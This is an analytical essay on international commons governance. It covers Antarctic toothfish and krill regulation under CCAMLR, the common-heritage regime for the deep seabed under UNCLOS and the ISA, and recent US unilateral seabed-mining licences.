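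Private groups also identified poachers. In 1997 environmental groups and fishing companies set up a clearing house called ISOFISH because they feared governments would act too slowly. COLTO, an association of legal toothfish companies, says it collected information on illegal operators through industry contacts and drew media attention to them. The legal companies had an interest in this because poachers were taking their fish.

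In 2000 the commission introduced a catch documentation scheme. Every toothfish catch needs a document stating which ship caught it, where, and how much it weighed. The state where the ship is registered must confirm that the catch was legal, and the document follows the fish through landing and export. Members refuse imports that lack this document. Poachers could still catch toothfish, but they had to forge the papers to sell it in the best markets.

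Lowering the price of undocumented fish could matter more than patrols. Suppose a poached cargo sells for $3 million, the voyage costs $1 million and the ship is worth $2 million. If patrols seize one ship in twenty along with its cargo, a poacher can expect to make about $1.75 million per voyage. Doubling the seizure rate only reduces this to $1.5 million. But if undocumented fish sells for a third of the normal price, the poacher can expect to lose about $150,000 per voyage even at the original seizure rate.

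Members must inspect every fishing vessel that brings toothfish into their ports. These inspections make documents harder to falsify because officials can compare them with what is in the hold. Coastal states also sent patrols. In August 2003 an Australian ship chased the Uruguayan-flagged *Viarsa 1* for 21 days from the waters near Heard Island into the South Atlantic, where South African and British vessels helped stop it. An Australian jury later acquitted the crew.

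### What reduced the poaching

World Fishing, a trade publication, reported that estimates presented to the commission in 2004 put the illegal catch in its waters at 10,070 tonnes in 2003 and 2,622 tonnes in 2004. Upton's figure works out at about 30,000 tonnes a year for the late 1990s. The estimates may not cover exactly the same waters, but the decline is too large for that difference to explain all of it.

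It is harder to say which remedy reduced poaching. TRAFFIC's *Patagonian Toothfish* suggests that coastal patrols, satellite monitoring and the catch documents may all have contributed. The documents alone were probably not enough, because poachers still took about 10,000 tonnes three years after the scheme began. The sharp drop came after members had added other controls, including American controls on retail sales. Poachers had also probably depleted some stocks, which would have made later voyages less profitable.

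France and Australia could police the waters around Kerguelen and Heard because other states accepted their title to the islands. Most of Antarctica has no such agreement about ownership, and no coastal state has that power on the high seas. The Australian Antarctic Program's *Illegal, unreported and unregulated fishing* still describes poaching there as a significant threat, and reports that ships have used deep-sea gillnets, which keep catching animals after a crew loses or discards them.

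### The dispute at South Georgia

Britain governs South Georgia, an island in the South Atlantic that Argentina also claims. The commission used to set a toothfish limit for the surrounding waters, but Russia has blocked a new one for several years. British-licensed ships have kept fishing there.

At the 2025 meeting, members disagreed about whether a fishery closes when no catch limit is agreed, according to CCAMLR's *Report of the Forty-fourth Meeting of the Commission* (2025). Britain argued that the rules require the commission to set limits where necessary but do not close a fishery when it fails to. Argentina replied that since 1986 nobody had been allowed to fish there without an agreed limit. It said it would be "the beginning of the end of the Convention" if members could do as they liked whenever consensus failed.

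Argentina's position would better protect the fish from a race to catch them, but it would also let one member close a fishery without a scientific reason. New Zealand pointed out that the scientific committee had found no scientific justification for blocking the catch limit. Russia wanted to put two of the British ships on the list of illegal vessels, but listing also requires consensus, and Britain objected.

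Importers had more effect. Argentina told the meeting that the main importing country had stopped buying the fish, and that a judge there had barred imports unless the commission set a catch limit. Trade controls can therefore affect members as well as outsiders, at least when the buyer thinks a member has broken a rule.

### The krill limit

Processors turn krill into meal and oil, mostly for fish farms but also for pet food and dietary supplements. The main fishery is in the south-west Atlantic sector, which CCAMLR calls Area 48. The overall limit there is 5.61 million tonnes a year, but members agreed not to exceed 620,000 tonnes, about 11 percent of that limit, until they had divided the total among smaller zones. CCAMLR calculated this lower figure, called the trigger level, by adding up the highest catches on record in each part of the sector, not by estimating how much krill the ecosystem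 can spare.

Another rule, Conservation Measure 51-07, spread the 620,000 tonnes across the sector. It allowed ships to take only 155,000 tonnes from the subarea around the Antarctic Peninsula, where many predators feed. The rule had an expiry date, and in late 2024 members failed to agree to renew it.

The following season, ships caught 624,917 tonnes of krill, passing the trigger level for the first time. About 58 percent, roughly 360,000 tonnes, came from the Peninsula subarea, more than twice what the old rule allowed. The fishery closed early, in August 2025 (Tomassoni 2025, *Record Krill Catch Prompts Early End to Fishing Season in Antarctica*). It closed early again on 12 August 2026, more than three months before the season was due to end (Walters 2026, *The krill crisis*).

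The closures show that states can cap a valuable harvest without settling who owns it. The fleets had to stop when they could have kept fishing for three more months. But the cap is not divided among the fleets, so they race to catch krill before the season closes. If ten equal ships fill the quota, a company that owns four of them gets 248,000 tonnes. Adding a fifth ship raises its catch to about 282,000 tonnes, and the extra 34,000 tonnes come entirely from its competitors. De Augustinis (2026), in *China and Norway push to increase krill harvests around Antarctica*, reports that China went from four vessels to five in 2025 and licensed a sixth in 2026, while Norway's operator planned a fourth.

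Voluntary restraint did little to slow this race. Chile told the commission that its companies had left the Peninsula subarea once the catch there reached the old cap of 155,000 tonnes. Other ships kept fishing and took about 200,000 tonnes more.

### The arguments over krill and protected areas

In 2009 CCAMLR promised to create a network of marine protected areas, where it would ban or restrict fishing. It has created only two, off the South Orkney Islands in 2009 and in the Ross Sea in 2016. The pending proposals would together protect 26 percent of the Southern Ocean, according to *CCAMLR fails to establish a new marine protected area in Antarctica* (Heath, 2026). Argentina and Chile proposed the one around the Antarctic Peninsula in 2017, and China and Russia have blocked it ever since.

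The krill and Peninsula disputes are now linked because each side can veto what the other wants. In 2025 Norway proposed nearly doubling the krill catch, with limits that varied by zone and season. Chile would not accept any increase unless the commission also created the Peninsula protected area. Matts Johansen, who runs the Norwegian krill company Aker BioMarine, told De Augustinis that China rejected the protected area after other members refused the higher quotas.

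| Proposal | Main objectors | What happens without agreement |
|---|---|---|
| **Restore the rule spreading the krill catch** | China; Walters also names Russia as blocking its renewal in 2024 | Ships may take all 620,000 tonnes from one subarea |
| **Raise the krill limit** | Chile, Australia, the EU and others, unless protection comes with it | The limit stays at 620,000 tonnes |
| **Protect the waters around the Peninsula** | China and Russia | The waters stay open to fishing |
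| **Set a toothfish limit at South Georgia** | Russia | Members disagree about whether anyone may fish |

A veto can therefore protect an existing limit as well as block a new one. The trigger level stays in force until members agree to change it, so the states that want to fish more cannot remove it alone. The spreading rule needed renewal, so its opponents could end it by blocking the renewal.

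The fishing states have a reasonable case for a higher total. Scientific advice discussed in 2022 supported a limit of 668,101 tonnes for the Peninsula subarea alone, more than the present cap for the whole sector. China argues that the rule for spreading out the catch no longer reflected the best science, that fishing concentrates where the krill are, and that nobody has shown that the 2025 catch did harm.

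However, heavy fishing in one place may be unsafe even when the total stock is large. Matthew Savoca, a whale researcher at Stanford, told De Augustinis that the industry's figure of 1 percent of the krill refers to an area about the size of Europe, while the ships work in two very small parts of it. The scientific committee advised that the current arrangement was not precautionary because of this concentration. Its advice weakens China's argument, since a precautionary rule is supposed to apply before anyone has proved harm. The advice does not rule out a larger catch if ships spread out and scientists monitor the effects.

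Russia objects that the proposals for protected areas identify no threat from fishing that would make them urgent. China wants each proposal to include baseline data, a full monitoring plan and an expiry date. Both countries argue that protected areas should meet a higher standard than fishing rules, because the commission reviews fishing rules every year but protected areas much less often. Most members reply that this reverses the burden of proof, because a fishery can then open on less evidence than the commission would need to close one. The demand for baseline data has some merit, since without it nobody can tell whether a protected area is working. But Russia also wants members to suspend discussion of all new areas until they have rewritten the general rules, which would delay even well-prepared proposals.

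The October 2026 meeting was the tenth in a row to end without a new protected area, and members also failed to agree on new krill rules. This time China submitted its own protected area proposal. Walters (2026), in *China's Antarctic marine protected area has a Soviet name*, reports that China was also seeking changes to the general rules that resembled Russia's. Key members agreed to hold extra talks on krill and the Peninsula before the 2027 meeting, according to a campaign statement in Eco News' *The Tide Is Turning* (2026).

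### Why krill is harder to protect than toothfish

Toothfish poachers from outside the commission had no vote in it and needed to sell their fish in its members' markets. Nearly every member gained from shutting them out, including those with their own toothfish fleets. The krill fleets, however, belong to members that help write the rules, and an effective limit would cost some of those members money.

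Requiring catch documents for krill, as for toothfish, would not solve this problem. A catch document shows that a ship followed the rules, and the current rules allow ships to take the entire krill quota from around the Peninsula. An importer could still refuse krill from there, but the catch would be lawful. In April 2026 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to support a five-year moratorium on krill fishing in the Southern Ocean. CCAMLR could adopt one only if Norway and China both agreed.

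## The deep seabed as the common heritage of mankind

On 1 November 1967 Arvid Pardo, the first UN ambassador from newly independent Malta, warned a General Assembly committee that states were about to divide up the ocean floor. He predicted a race "surpassing in magnitude and in its implication last century's colonial scramble", according to the UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 1515th Meeting* (1967).

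Pardo blamed the 1958 rule that let a country's continental shelf extend as far out as the country could drill. The Japanese lawyer Shigeru Oda concluded from this rule that the whole ocean floor was already continental shelf, divided between states at the midpoint between opposite coasts. Pardo said this reading would give rights over millions of square miles to the owners of islands such as Clipperton, which France had acquired with a declaration from a ship. He told poorer coastal states not to expect much from such a division, because countries with the technology would not let a theoretical boundary keep them from rich deposits. He thought countries would race for the seabed even more for military dominance than for wealth.

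The wealth was mainly in manganese nodules, potato-shaped lumps on the seabed that also contain nickel, copper and cobalt. Pardo took his figures from a book by John Mero, who calculated that the Pacific nodules held enough nickel for 150,000 years at the 1960 rate of consumption, compared with 100 years for known reserves on land. Mero thought a company could mine and process a ton of nodules for $28.50 and sell the metals for $40 to $100.

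In a note the United Nations had circulated that August, Malta proposed an international agency that would hold the seabed as trustee for all countries and spend the net proceeds mainly on the poor ones. Pardo quoted the phrase "common heritage" from a lawyers' conference that had applied it to the high seas in July. An American congressman complained that there was no rush. But Senator Claiborne Pell told the UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 1774th Meeting* (1970) that he too had feared a new area of conflict on the ocean floor, and had put proposals to the US Senate in the autumn of 1967.

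### From a moratorium to a treaty

Two years after the UN set up a committee on the seabed, the committee had not agreed on any legal principles. In December 1969 the UN General Assembly (1969) declared that until an international regime existed, states and companies were "bound to refrain from all activities of exploitation" on the deep seabed, and that nobody should recognise a claim to it. The resolution passed by 62 votes to 28, with 28 abstentions. Most of the countries closest to being able to mine the seabed opposed it. Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states. This one also did not mention exploration, so companies could keep surveying.

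A year later the UN General Assembly adopted the *Declaration of Principles Governing the Sea-Bed and the Ocean Floor* (1970) by 108 votes to none, with 14 abstentions. It declared the deep seabed and its resources the common heritage of mankind. It also provided that scientific research could not support a claim, much as the Antarctic Treaty had for activities in Antarctica.

The Declaration was easier to support than the moratorium because governments could vote for common heritage without deciding who would mine, who would keep the money or how much seabed would be left after coastal states had taken their share. Under the Declaration, an "international regime to be established" would govern all mining, and the boundary of the area was "yet to be determined".

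The conference that had to decide these questions lasted from 1973 to 1982. Developing countries wanted an international body to do the mining itself, while industrial countries wanted one that would only license companies. In a report published by the United Nations, Paul Engo, the Cameroonian who chaired the seabed negotiations, accepted in 1977 that only a few had the technology and that the new body would have to find a way to work with them. The negotiators had no precedent to follow and, according to a later UN conference record, were writing rules on assumptions that might prove wrong.

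### The elements of common heritage

Lawyers usually break the principle down into five elements. States accept most of them in general terms and disagree about what they require.

| Element | What is widely accepted | What is disputed |
|---|---|---|
| **No appropriation** | No state, company or person may own part of the Area | Whether a state outside UNCLOS may let companies take minerals |
| **Joint management** | An international body acts for everyone | Whether it should mine or only license others |
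| **Shared benefits** | Sharing must be equitable and consider poorer countries' needs | Who gets how much, and whether technology counts as a benefit |
| **Peaceful use** | States may use the Area only for peaceful purposes | Whether this excludes all military activity or only aggression |
| **Protection for later generations** | Miners must protect the marine environment | Whether states owe anything to people not yet born |

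The dispute over appropriation began as a disagreement about existing law. *Making Rules for Governing Global Commons* (Bräuninger and König, 2000) explains that most industrial maritime states thought the seabed belonged to nobody, so anyone able to recover its minerals could keep them, while developing countries thought it belonged to everyone and that all should get a share.

Protection for future generations has the weakest basis in the texts of any element. The 1970 Declaration requires states to prevent pollution and conserve natural resources, but it never mentions future generations. Those who include the element reason that "mankind" covers people who will live later. The Moon Agreement of 1979 does mention future generations. The question matters in practice for nodules, because a single nodule grows by only a few millimetres in a million years and a mined field would not recover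 on any human timescale. Pardo had made nodules sound renewable by repeating Mero's claim that they were forming faster than the world was using some of their metals.

### How Part XI shares out mine sites

Part XI of UNCLOS applies these principles to the Area, the seabed beyond national jurisdiction. Every party to UNCLOS automatically belongs to the International Seabed Authority (ISA). All members sit in its Assembly, and 36 sit on its Council, which makes most of the important decisions. A company that wants to mine needs a member state to sponsor it. A commission of experts reviews its application, and the Council decides whether to grant a contract.

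The ISA also has a mining arm, called the Enterprise, which would explore and mine on behalf of everyone. Under the parallel system, private companies and the Enterprise were to operate alongside each other. Only the companies had surveyed the seabed, however, so finding good sites for the Enterprise was difficult.

The solution is like having one child cut a cake and the other choose a piece. An applicant surveys an area large enough for two mines, divides it into two parts of equal estimated commercial value and gives the ISA its data on both. The ISA then reserves one part for the Enterprise or for developing countries, and the applicant gets a contract for the other.

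Suppose the whole area is worth $2 billion. If the applicant divides it into two parts of equal value, it keeps $1 billion whichever part the ISA reserves. If it divides the area into parts worth $1.4 billion and $0.6 billion, the ISA reserves the more valuable part and the applicant keeps $0.6 billion. Any uneven division leaves the applicant with the less valuable part, so even an applicant that cares only about its own profit does best by dividing the value equally.

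This works only if the ISA can tell which part is better. Suppose one part is worth $1.4 billion and the other $0.6 billion, but the applicant's data make them look equal. The ISA has to guess, so the applicant expects to keep $1 billion on average, no more than it would from an honest division. To profit, it has to mislead the ISA about which part is better. It could deliberately sample the rich part badly, so that this part looked worth $0.9 billion and the poor part $1.1 billion. The ISA would then reserve the poor part and leave the applicant the one worth $1.4 billion.

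The ISA could choose by tossing a coin, which would bring the applicant's average back to $1 billion. But the applicant would then have no reason to divide the area equally, and the Enterprise would often get the poor part. A better safeguard is to compare the applicant's data with independent surveys, though these are expensive at depths of several kilometres.

Nodules lie on or near the surface of the seabed, where many of them can be photographed. Metal sulphides around hot vents and the crusts on underwater mountains are harder to value in advance. The ISA's rules for sulphides and crusts, adopted in 2010 and 2012, let an applicant offer the Enterprise a share of at least 20 percent in a joint venture instead of a reserved site. The Enterprise's share is worth more if the deposit turns out to be richer than the data suggested, so the applicant gains less by hiding what it knows, though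 it could still understate its profits.

### Making the reserved half worth something

Even a site worth $1 billion to a company with ships would be worth very little to the Enterprise without ships of its own. The 1982 text therefore required member states to finance the Enterprise's first mine, half with interest-free loans and half by guaranteeing its debts. Companies with contracts also had to sell the Enterprise their mining technology on fair commercial terms if it could not buy the equivalent on the open market. They had the same duty to developing countries that wanted to mine reserved sites.

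The 1982 text also limited production, to protect countries that mined the same metals on land. Pardo had warned that unrestricted mining of nodules would hold down the prices of minerals that several countries' economies depended on. The limit allowed seabed mines to supply roughly five years' growth in world nickel consumption, plus 60 percent of the growth after that. If consumption grew steadily by 30,000 tonnes a year, the limit would be about 150,000 tonnes when mining began and about 330,000 tonnes ten years later. It was meant to be temporary, but it would have covered the years in which the first investors hoped to recover their money.

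### Why industrial states refused in 1982

The conference adopted UNCLOS in April 1982 by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. The United States voted against it, and Britain and West Germany abstained. President Ronald Reagan's administration objected that the seabed rules would deter mining, force companies to sell technology and give the United States too little influence over decisions. It also objected that a later review conference could adopt amendments that would bind the United States without its consent.

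Influence may have mattered as much as money, because the treaty left many details to future votes. Bräuninger and König used the positions of 149 states on six seabed policies to estimate how each state could expect to fare under different voting rules. They found that these expectations helped explain which states supported or opposed the 1982 rules. However, they left technology transfer out of the comparison, so their result can't show whether a better voting rule alone would have satisfied the United States.

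The refusal threatened the whole arrangement because the countries outside it produced more than 60 percent of the world's gross national product and included most of those able to mine. In 1989 the Group of 77, the main coalition of developing countries, signalled that it would renegotiate. Negotiators completed the Implementation Agreement in July 1994, a few months before UNCLOS entered into force, so the seabed rules never operated in their 1982 form.

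| Subject | 1982 text | 1994 Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| **The Enterprise** | Members finance its first mine | No duty to finance it; it must begin with joint ventures |
| **Technology** | Contractors can be made to sell it | No compulsory sale; buyers use the open market or joint ventures |
| **Production** | Ceiling based on nickel consumption | No ceiling; trade rules restrict subsidies |
| **Council seats** | None guaranteed to the United States | One for the state with the largest economy in 1994, if it joins |
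| **Council votes** | Two-thirds, three-quarters or consensus, depending on the subject | Usually two-thirds, but a majority within any of four interest groups can block a decision |
| **Amendments** | A review conference can bind states that object | The special procedure no longer applies |
| **Fees** | $500,000 to apply, then $1 million a year until production | $250,000 to apply for exploration or mining; no annual fee until production |
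| **Producers on land** | A compensation scheme or other help | A fund that depends on the ISA's surplus |

The change in voting gave investors and consumers the power to block most decisions. The largest consumers have four seats and the largest investors another four, and three states in either group can block a decision even if the other 33 members agree.

Developing countries kept the ban on claims, the reserved sites, the duty to share benefits and the ISA's sole power to license mining in the Area, but they lost most of the means of making the Enterprise a real competitor. In return, nearly every industrial country joined UNCLOS. The United States signed the 1994 Agreement but has never joined UNCLOS, because the Senate has not approved it. Moltz attributes its absence to dislike of the redistributive clauses, but few of those clauses remained after 1994, so this explains the US position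 in 1982 better than its position since 1994.

### Three verdicts on the regime

No state claims sovereignty over the Area, not even the United States, which is outside UNCLOS. Supporters credit the regime with preventing such claims, but there is little evidence that any state was about to make one. Companies wanted a secure right to mine a site, which doesn't require sovereignty. States that wanted more seabed could extend their own shelves and, under UNCLOS, gained economic zones reaching 200 nautical miles from shore. So part of the scramble Pardo had warned of became an agreed division of the seabed nearer land. The regime probably made claims to the Area harder to justify.

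The 1994 Agreement removed the production ceiling, the compulsory sale of technology and the annual fee before production, but no commercial mine opened in the next three decades. Companies also opened no mines under the seabed mining laws that several industrial countries had passed in the early 1980s. This suggests that the regime was not what prevented mining, as critics say, although the 1982 terms might well have made mining unprofitable if anyone had mined under them.

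For most of the period, then, the remaining explanation is the most convincing one, that the nodules were not worth mining. According to Rabitz's *Mining Beyond National Jurisdiction* (2023), interest rose in the 1970s because people expected shortages of metals on land and overestimated how easily they could recover them from the sea, and it fell in the 1980s when the technical problems became clear. Pardo's speech also exposed a weakness in Mero's figures. A seabed operation large enough to supply all the nickel the United States used would also produce three times as much manganese as the country used. That much metal would lower the price, which would in turn reduce Mero's figure of $40 to $100 a ton.

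The absence of mining is therefore weak evidence that states would obey the regime if breaking it were profitable. States' compliance with the Outer Space Treaty's ban on lunar claims is weak evidence for the same reason.

More recently, the lack of rules may have begun to discourage exploration. The chair of the ISA's expert commission reported in July 2026 that many contractors had spent much less on exploration than they planned, and that they blamed the absence of mining regulations. Contractors have an interest in saying so, and doubts about metal prices would also explain the low spending.

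### The mining code after the 2026 sessions

The ISA has rules for exploration but not for commercial mining. By July 2026 it had issued 31 exploration contracts, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026). In 2021 the Pacific island state of Nauru used a clause of the 1994 Agreement that gave the Council two years to finish the mining rules, and the Council missed that deadline in July 2023. If a company now applies to mine, the Council has to consider the application even without the rules, but members disagree about whether it could refuse the application.

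The Council negotiated again in March and July 2026, but dpa-AFX's *Tiefseebergbau* (2026) reported that the year's sessions ended without an agreed code. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026) describes progress on test mining, regional environmental plans and rules to stop one company or country from controlling too many sites. Delegates still disagreed about inspectors' powers, the review of payments, and whether the ISA should consider an application for a region whose environmental plan it is revising. Forty-six countries now support a moratorium or a precautionary pause.

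The Council can adopt the code only by consensus, so one member can block it. As with Antarctic krill, the effect of a veto depends on what happens without agreement. The lack of rules has in practice kept commercial mining from starting under the ISA, which suits the countries that want a pause, but it does not stop companies from seeking permission elsewhere. Mathlouthi (2026) writes in *The plume carries no flag* that the United States has begun to license mining under its own law while the ISA's code remains unadopted. China told the Council in July that agreeing on the code would be the best response to unilateral mining. Campaigners replied that the draft was unfit to adopt and that the ISA should not let outside pressure rush it.

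The ISA has also had trouble disciplining its own contractors. It opened an inquiry into possible breaches by several of them, and two companies, sponsored by Nauru and Tonga, took it to court over the procedure. These are the first contentious cases before the Seabed Disputes Chamber, the court UNCLOS set up for such disputes, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026). The Chamber has ordered provisional measures. In July the Council extended the Nauru-sponsored company's exploration contract while the inquiry continued, and many delegations insisted that the extension did not settle whether the company had complied.

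Both companies belong to The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, and hold sites reserved for developing countries. The cake-cutting procedure can secure a good site for developing countries without ensuring that they receive most of the profit. Delegates are still drafting a test of who effectively controls an applicant. Earth Negotiations Bulletin also reports that mining applications made outside the ISA overlap about 80,000 square kilometres of reserved sites.

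No rules yet exist for sharing the proceeds. Each country's share would depend heavily on the formula. If the ISA had $500 million a year to distribute, an equal division among its 176 members would give each a little under $3 million. A division by population would give India about $100 million and Tuvalu less than $1,000. The ISA's Finance Committee has been developing another option, a common heritage fund. At the July session, Costa Rica, Brazil and several others asked the committee to study all the options and to have sharing rules ready before mining begins.

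The Council also failed again to agree on how to elect the Economic Planning Commission, which would assess the harm to developing countries that mine the same metals on land. Oceans North, a conservation group, cited a model in which those countries lose $1.9 billion in a peak year of seabed mining, far more than the ISA would earn that year. The estimate depends on uncertain metal prices and production. If it is roughly right, the ISA could give those countries everything it earned and they would still be worse off than if nobody had mined the seabed.

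## National seabed mining laws outside the common regime

Defection means acting outside an agreed regime to take gains that it forbids or reserves for everyone. A state that licenses a company to mine the Area and keep the proceeds defects even if it never joined UNCLOS. But a non-member breaks no promise by doing so, so other states have fewer ways to respond than they would against a member. Nauru, a member, has used one of the regime's own deadlines to press for mining. This is not defection, because its mine would still need the ISA's approval and be subject to the ISA's charges.

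| | Example | Does it break the treaty? | What the ISA and its members can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A state that never joined** | The United States | No, though it may break customary law | Put pressure on the companies and members that help it |
| **A member that breaks the rules** | A member that lets its companies mine under an American permit | Yes | Take it to the Seabed Disputes Chamber; suspend its rights for gross and persistent violations |
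| **A member that uses the rules to force the pace** | Nauru | No | Finish the mining rules, or decide on an application without them |

### The laws of the 1980s

The US Congress passed the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act in June 1980, while governments were still negotiating UNCLOS. The Act lets the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) license American companies to explore the deep seabed and issue permits to mine it. Congress meant it as a stopgap. *Are UNCLOS States Parties Ready to Meet their Obligation to Ensure*, an article on a blog of UiT The Arctic University of Norway, points out that one of the Act's stated purposes is to encourage a treaty that would define the common heritage of mankind. The Act allowed no commercial mining before 1988. It also imposed a temporary tax of 0.75 percent of the metals' value, which was to go into a fund for sharing with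 other countries under the future treaty. A mine that sold $500 million of metal a year would have paid $3.75 million.

West Germany passed a similar law in August 1980, Britain and France in 1981, and the Soviet Union and Japan in 1982.

The American Act lets a company keep the minerals it mines without claiming the seabed they came from, because the Act regulates people instead of territory. It disclaims sovereignty over the deep seabed and ownership of its resources, and treats mining as a freedom of the high seas, like fishing. But an American licence only keeps other Americans off a site, so a French or Soviet company could take the same nodules without breaking American law.

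The licensing states therefore agreed to respect one another's sites. The United States, Britain, France and West Germany made a first agreement on overlapping applications in September 1982. In August 1984 those four, with Belgium, Italy, Japan and the Netherlands, agreed not to license a site that another had already licensed. France, Japan and the Soviet Union also signed UNCLOS, so they could wait to see which regime would suit them better.

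Agreements between licensing states to respect one another's sites make it more attractive to stay outside the common regime. Suppose a company would earn $1 billion from a mine if nobody else worked the site, and an ISA contract guarantees that nobody else will. Under a national licence alone, there is an even chance that a foreign rival takes the nodules first, so the licence is worth $500 million. The company would then pay up to $500 million for an ISA contract. If an agreement cuts the risk to one in ten, the national licence is worth $900 million, and the company would pay the ISA only up to $100 million.

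When the negotiators of UNCLOS adopted the treaty in April 1982, they also adopted a resolution that let each company or state that had already spent at least $30 million on seabed mining reserve an exploration site of up to 150,000 square kilometres. The national laws probably helped to win this concession, since investors who could get a site from their own governments had little reason to accept a treaty that offered them nothing.

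The licences are less likely to have forced the larger concessions of the 1994 Agreement. NOAA had issued four exploration licences in 1984, but ten years later the companies still had not mined, and a threat to open an unprofitable mine carried little weight. Industrial countries had more leverage from refusing to join the Convention. Lockheed Martin still holds two of the licences, and NOAA has never issued a permit to mine.

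### Nauru and the two-year rule

In June 2021 Nauru invoked the clause of the 1994 Agreement that gives the Council two years to finish the mining rules. It did so for Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI), a subsidiary of The Metals Company. If the Council misses the deadline, it must still "consider and provisionally approve" an application.

The clause weakens the veto of states that oppose mining, because after two years they can no longer block it just by refusing to agree on the rules. If the ISA's expert commission recommends an application and the usual voting procedure applies, the Council can refuse it only by a two-thirds majority that includes a majority in each of its four interest groups. Two of the four largest investor states could then be enough to prevent a refusal.

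Since the deadline passed, the Council has said repeatedly that nobody should mine without rules, but that doesn't settle what it would do with an actual application. Some lawyers read "provisionally approve" as an instruction, while others think a duty to "consider" an application must include the power to reject it. Nauru told the ISA in late 2024 that NORI would apply by the end of June 2025. But in March 2025, just before the last day of a Council session, delegates learned that The Metals Company's American subsidiary planned to apply to the United States.

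Some lawyers blame the ISA's slowness for this. Völkerrechtsblog (2025), a German international law blog, published an argument that the ISA should have adopted its rules quickly because powerful states such as the United States would not wait forever. UiT's article replies that nothing the ISA drafted would have changed minds in Washington. Delay probably explains much of The Metals Company's decision, since the company had spent more than half a billion dollars and had no rules to apply under. It explains less about the American government, which was mainly concerned about China's control of mineral supplies, or about the companies founded after the government changed its policy.

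### The American applications since 2025

In April 2025 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up licences and permits for seabed mining, including in areas beyond national jurisdiction. The order does not mention the ISA or international law. NOAA called deep-sea mining "the next gold rush". Within days of the order, The Metals Company USA applied for two exploration licences and a mining permit in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, a nodule-rich part of the Pacific between Hawaii and Mexico. According to Antsygina's *The Order That Changed More Than It Granted*, the sites overlap substantially with those that NORI and its sister company, Tonga Offshore Mining (TOML), hold under ISA contracts.

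In January 2026 NOAA changed its regulations, and companies can now apply for an exploration licence and a mining permit together. The Metals Company has since pursued two applications:

| | USA-A | USA-B |
|---|---|---|
| **What it asks for** | An exploration licence and a mining permit | An exploration licence |
| **Progress in 2026** | NOAA found it complete in April and took comments until 19 October | NOAA certified it in May |
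| **What is pending** | Certification, an environmental impact statement and a final decision | The licence, and a lawsuit over the certification |

Certification is a finding that an applicant meets the Act's requirements, such as having the necessary money and technology. It does not authorise mining. *The Metals Company’s seabed exploration license application passes regulatory milestone* puts the USA-B area at about 122,000 square kilometres, with an estimated 1.02 billion tonnes of nodules.

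On 30 September 2026 two conservation groups sued NOAA over the USA-B certification, alleging that the agency withheld studies and other documents the public had a right to see (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026). If the groups win, NOAA may have to publish the material and repeat the certification, but the court would not have to decide whether the United States may license mining in the Area.

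Reports differ on what NOAA will decide next. *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026), a Reuters story in Marine Technology News, says the company expects a decision on its licence and permit by mid-December. But *TMC the metals (NASDAQ:TMC) Announces Quarterly Earnings Results, Hits Expectations* (Hupp, 2026) says the coming decision is on certification. Hupp's account is more plausible, because Mining Connection lists a draft environmental statement, public comment and a final statement between certification and the permit, and the company expected the whole process to run into early 2027. NOAA had announced no decision by early December, so Mathlouthi's statement that the United States has begun to license commercial mining is premature.

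Other companies are following, and NOAA said it had received more than ten applications by late January 2026. A subsidiary of Deep Sea Minerals, a Vancouver company, later applied for an area that could reach 150,000 square kilometres, according to Schuler (2026), in *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move*.

The United States has also begun leasing its own seabed. In November 2026 it held its first auction of deep-sea mineral leases, for an area off American Samoa. Tomassoni (2026), in *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases*, reports that a private company bid $6 million for access to 31.5 million acres, or about 19 cents an acre. The auction has legal problems because a judge had thrown out the federal fisheries agency's approval of it, according to The Northern Miner's *Court ruling clouds US seabed auction in South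 Pacific* (2026). But a coastal state has exclusive rights to the minerals of its continental shelf, so the auction takes nothing from the common heritage. For this reason, *The Risks of U.S. Deep-Sea Mining*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends that the United States concentrate on its own shelf.

### Does the ban on unilateral mining bind the United States?

UNCLOS does not bind the United States as a treaty, so the dispute is about customary international law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. A rule becomes custom when states generally follow it because they believe the law requires it. A state that persistently objected while the rule was forming can be exempt from it.

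The American case is that the United States did object to the common regime. It voted against the UN's moratorium on seabed mining in 1969 and against UNCLOS in 1982, and it passed its own mining law in between. In March 1983 President Reagan declared that deep seabed mining remained a lawful freedom of the high seas, open to all nations. Gerard Barron, chief executive of The Metals Company, also argues that it is unfair for ISA members to act shocked that the company turned to a long-standing American law when they had failed to produce the rules they promised. He may be right about the delay, but it does not show what customary international law permits.

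The ISA's secretary-general, Leticia Carvalho, says the ban on unilateral mining binds every state, including those that never ratified UNCLOS. China and the European Commission also consider the American policy a violation of international law. They can point out that the United States voted for the 1970 declaration that made the seabed the common heritage of mankind. It later signed the 1994 Agreement, was a provisional member of the ISA until 1998, and for decades did nothing about seabed mining except renew old licences. American officials also describe much of UNCLOS as customary law when doing so serves American interests. A state claiming exemption from a customary rule as a persistent objector would normally have objected more consistently.

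However, the evidence that the ban became customary law is weaker than the ISA's 176 members suggest, because members that obey UNCLOS may simply be keeping a treaty. The American lawyer Richard Baxter noticed a paradox in 1970: as more states join a treaty, fewer remain outside it whose behaviour could show that its rules bind everyone. The absence of mining outside the ISA doesn't prove much either, because mining wasn't profitable.

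The answer may also depend on which rule is in question. A ban on claiming sovereignty over the Area is very probably customary international law, and American law accepts it. A customary ban on mining without the ISA's permission is harder to establish because it would make a state obey an organisation it chose not to join, so the American position on that point is at least arguable.

Mathlouthi avoids the ownership question by arguing that the duties to prevent pollution, take reasonable care and assess environmental effects in advance are customary law even if the rules for sharing out minerals are not. The United States would then be responsible for sediment that drifts out of a licensed site. This argument is easier to defend, but it limits how the United States may license mining without barring it from doing so.

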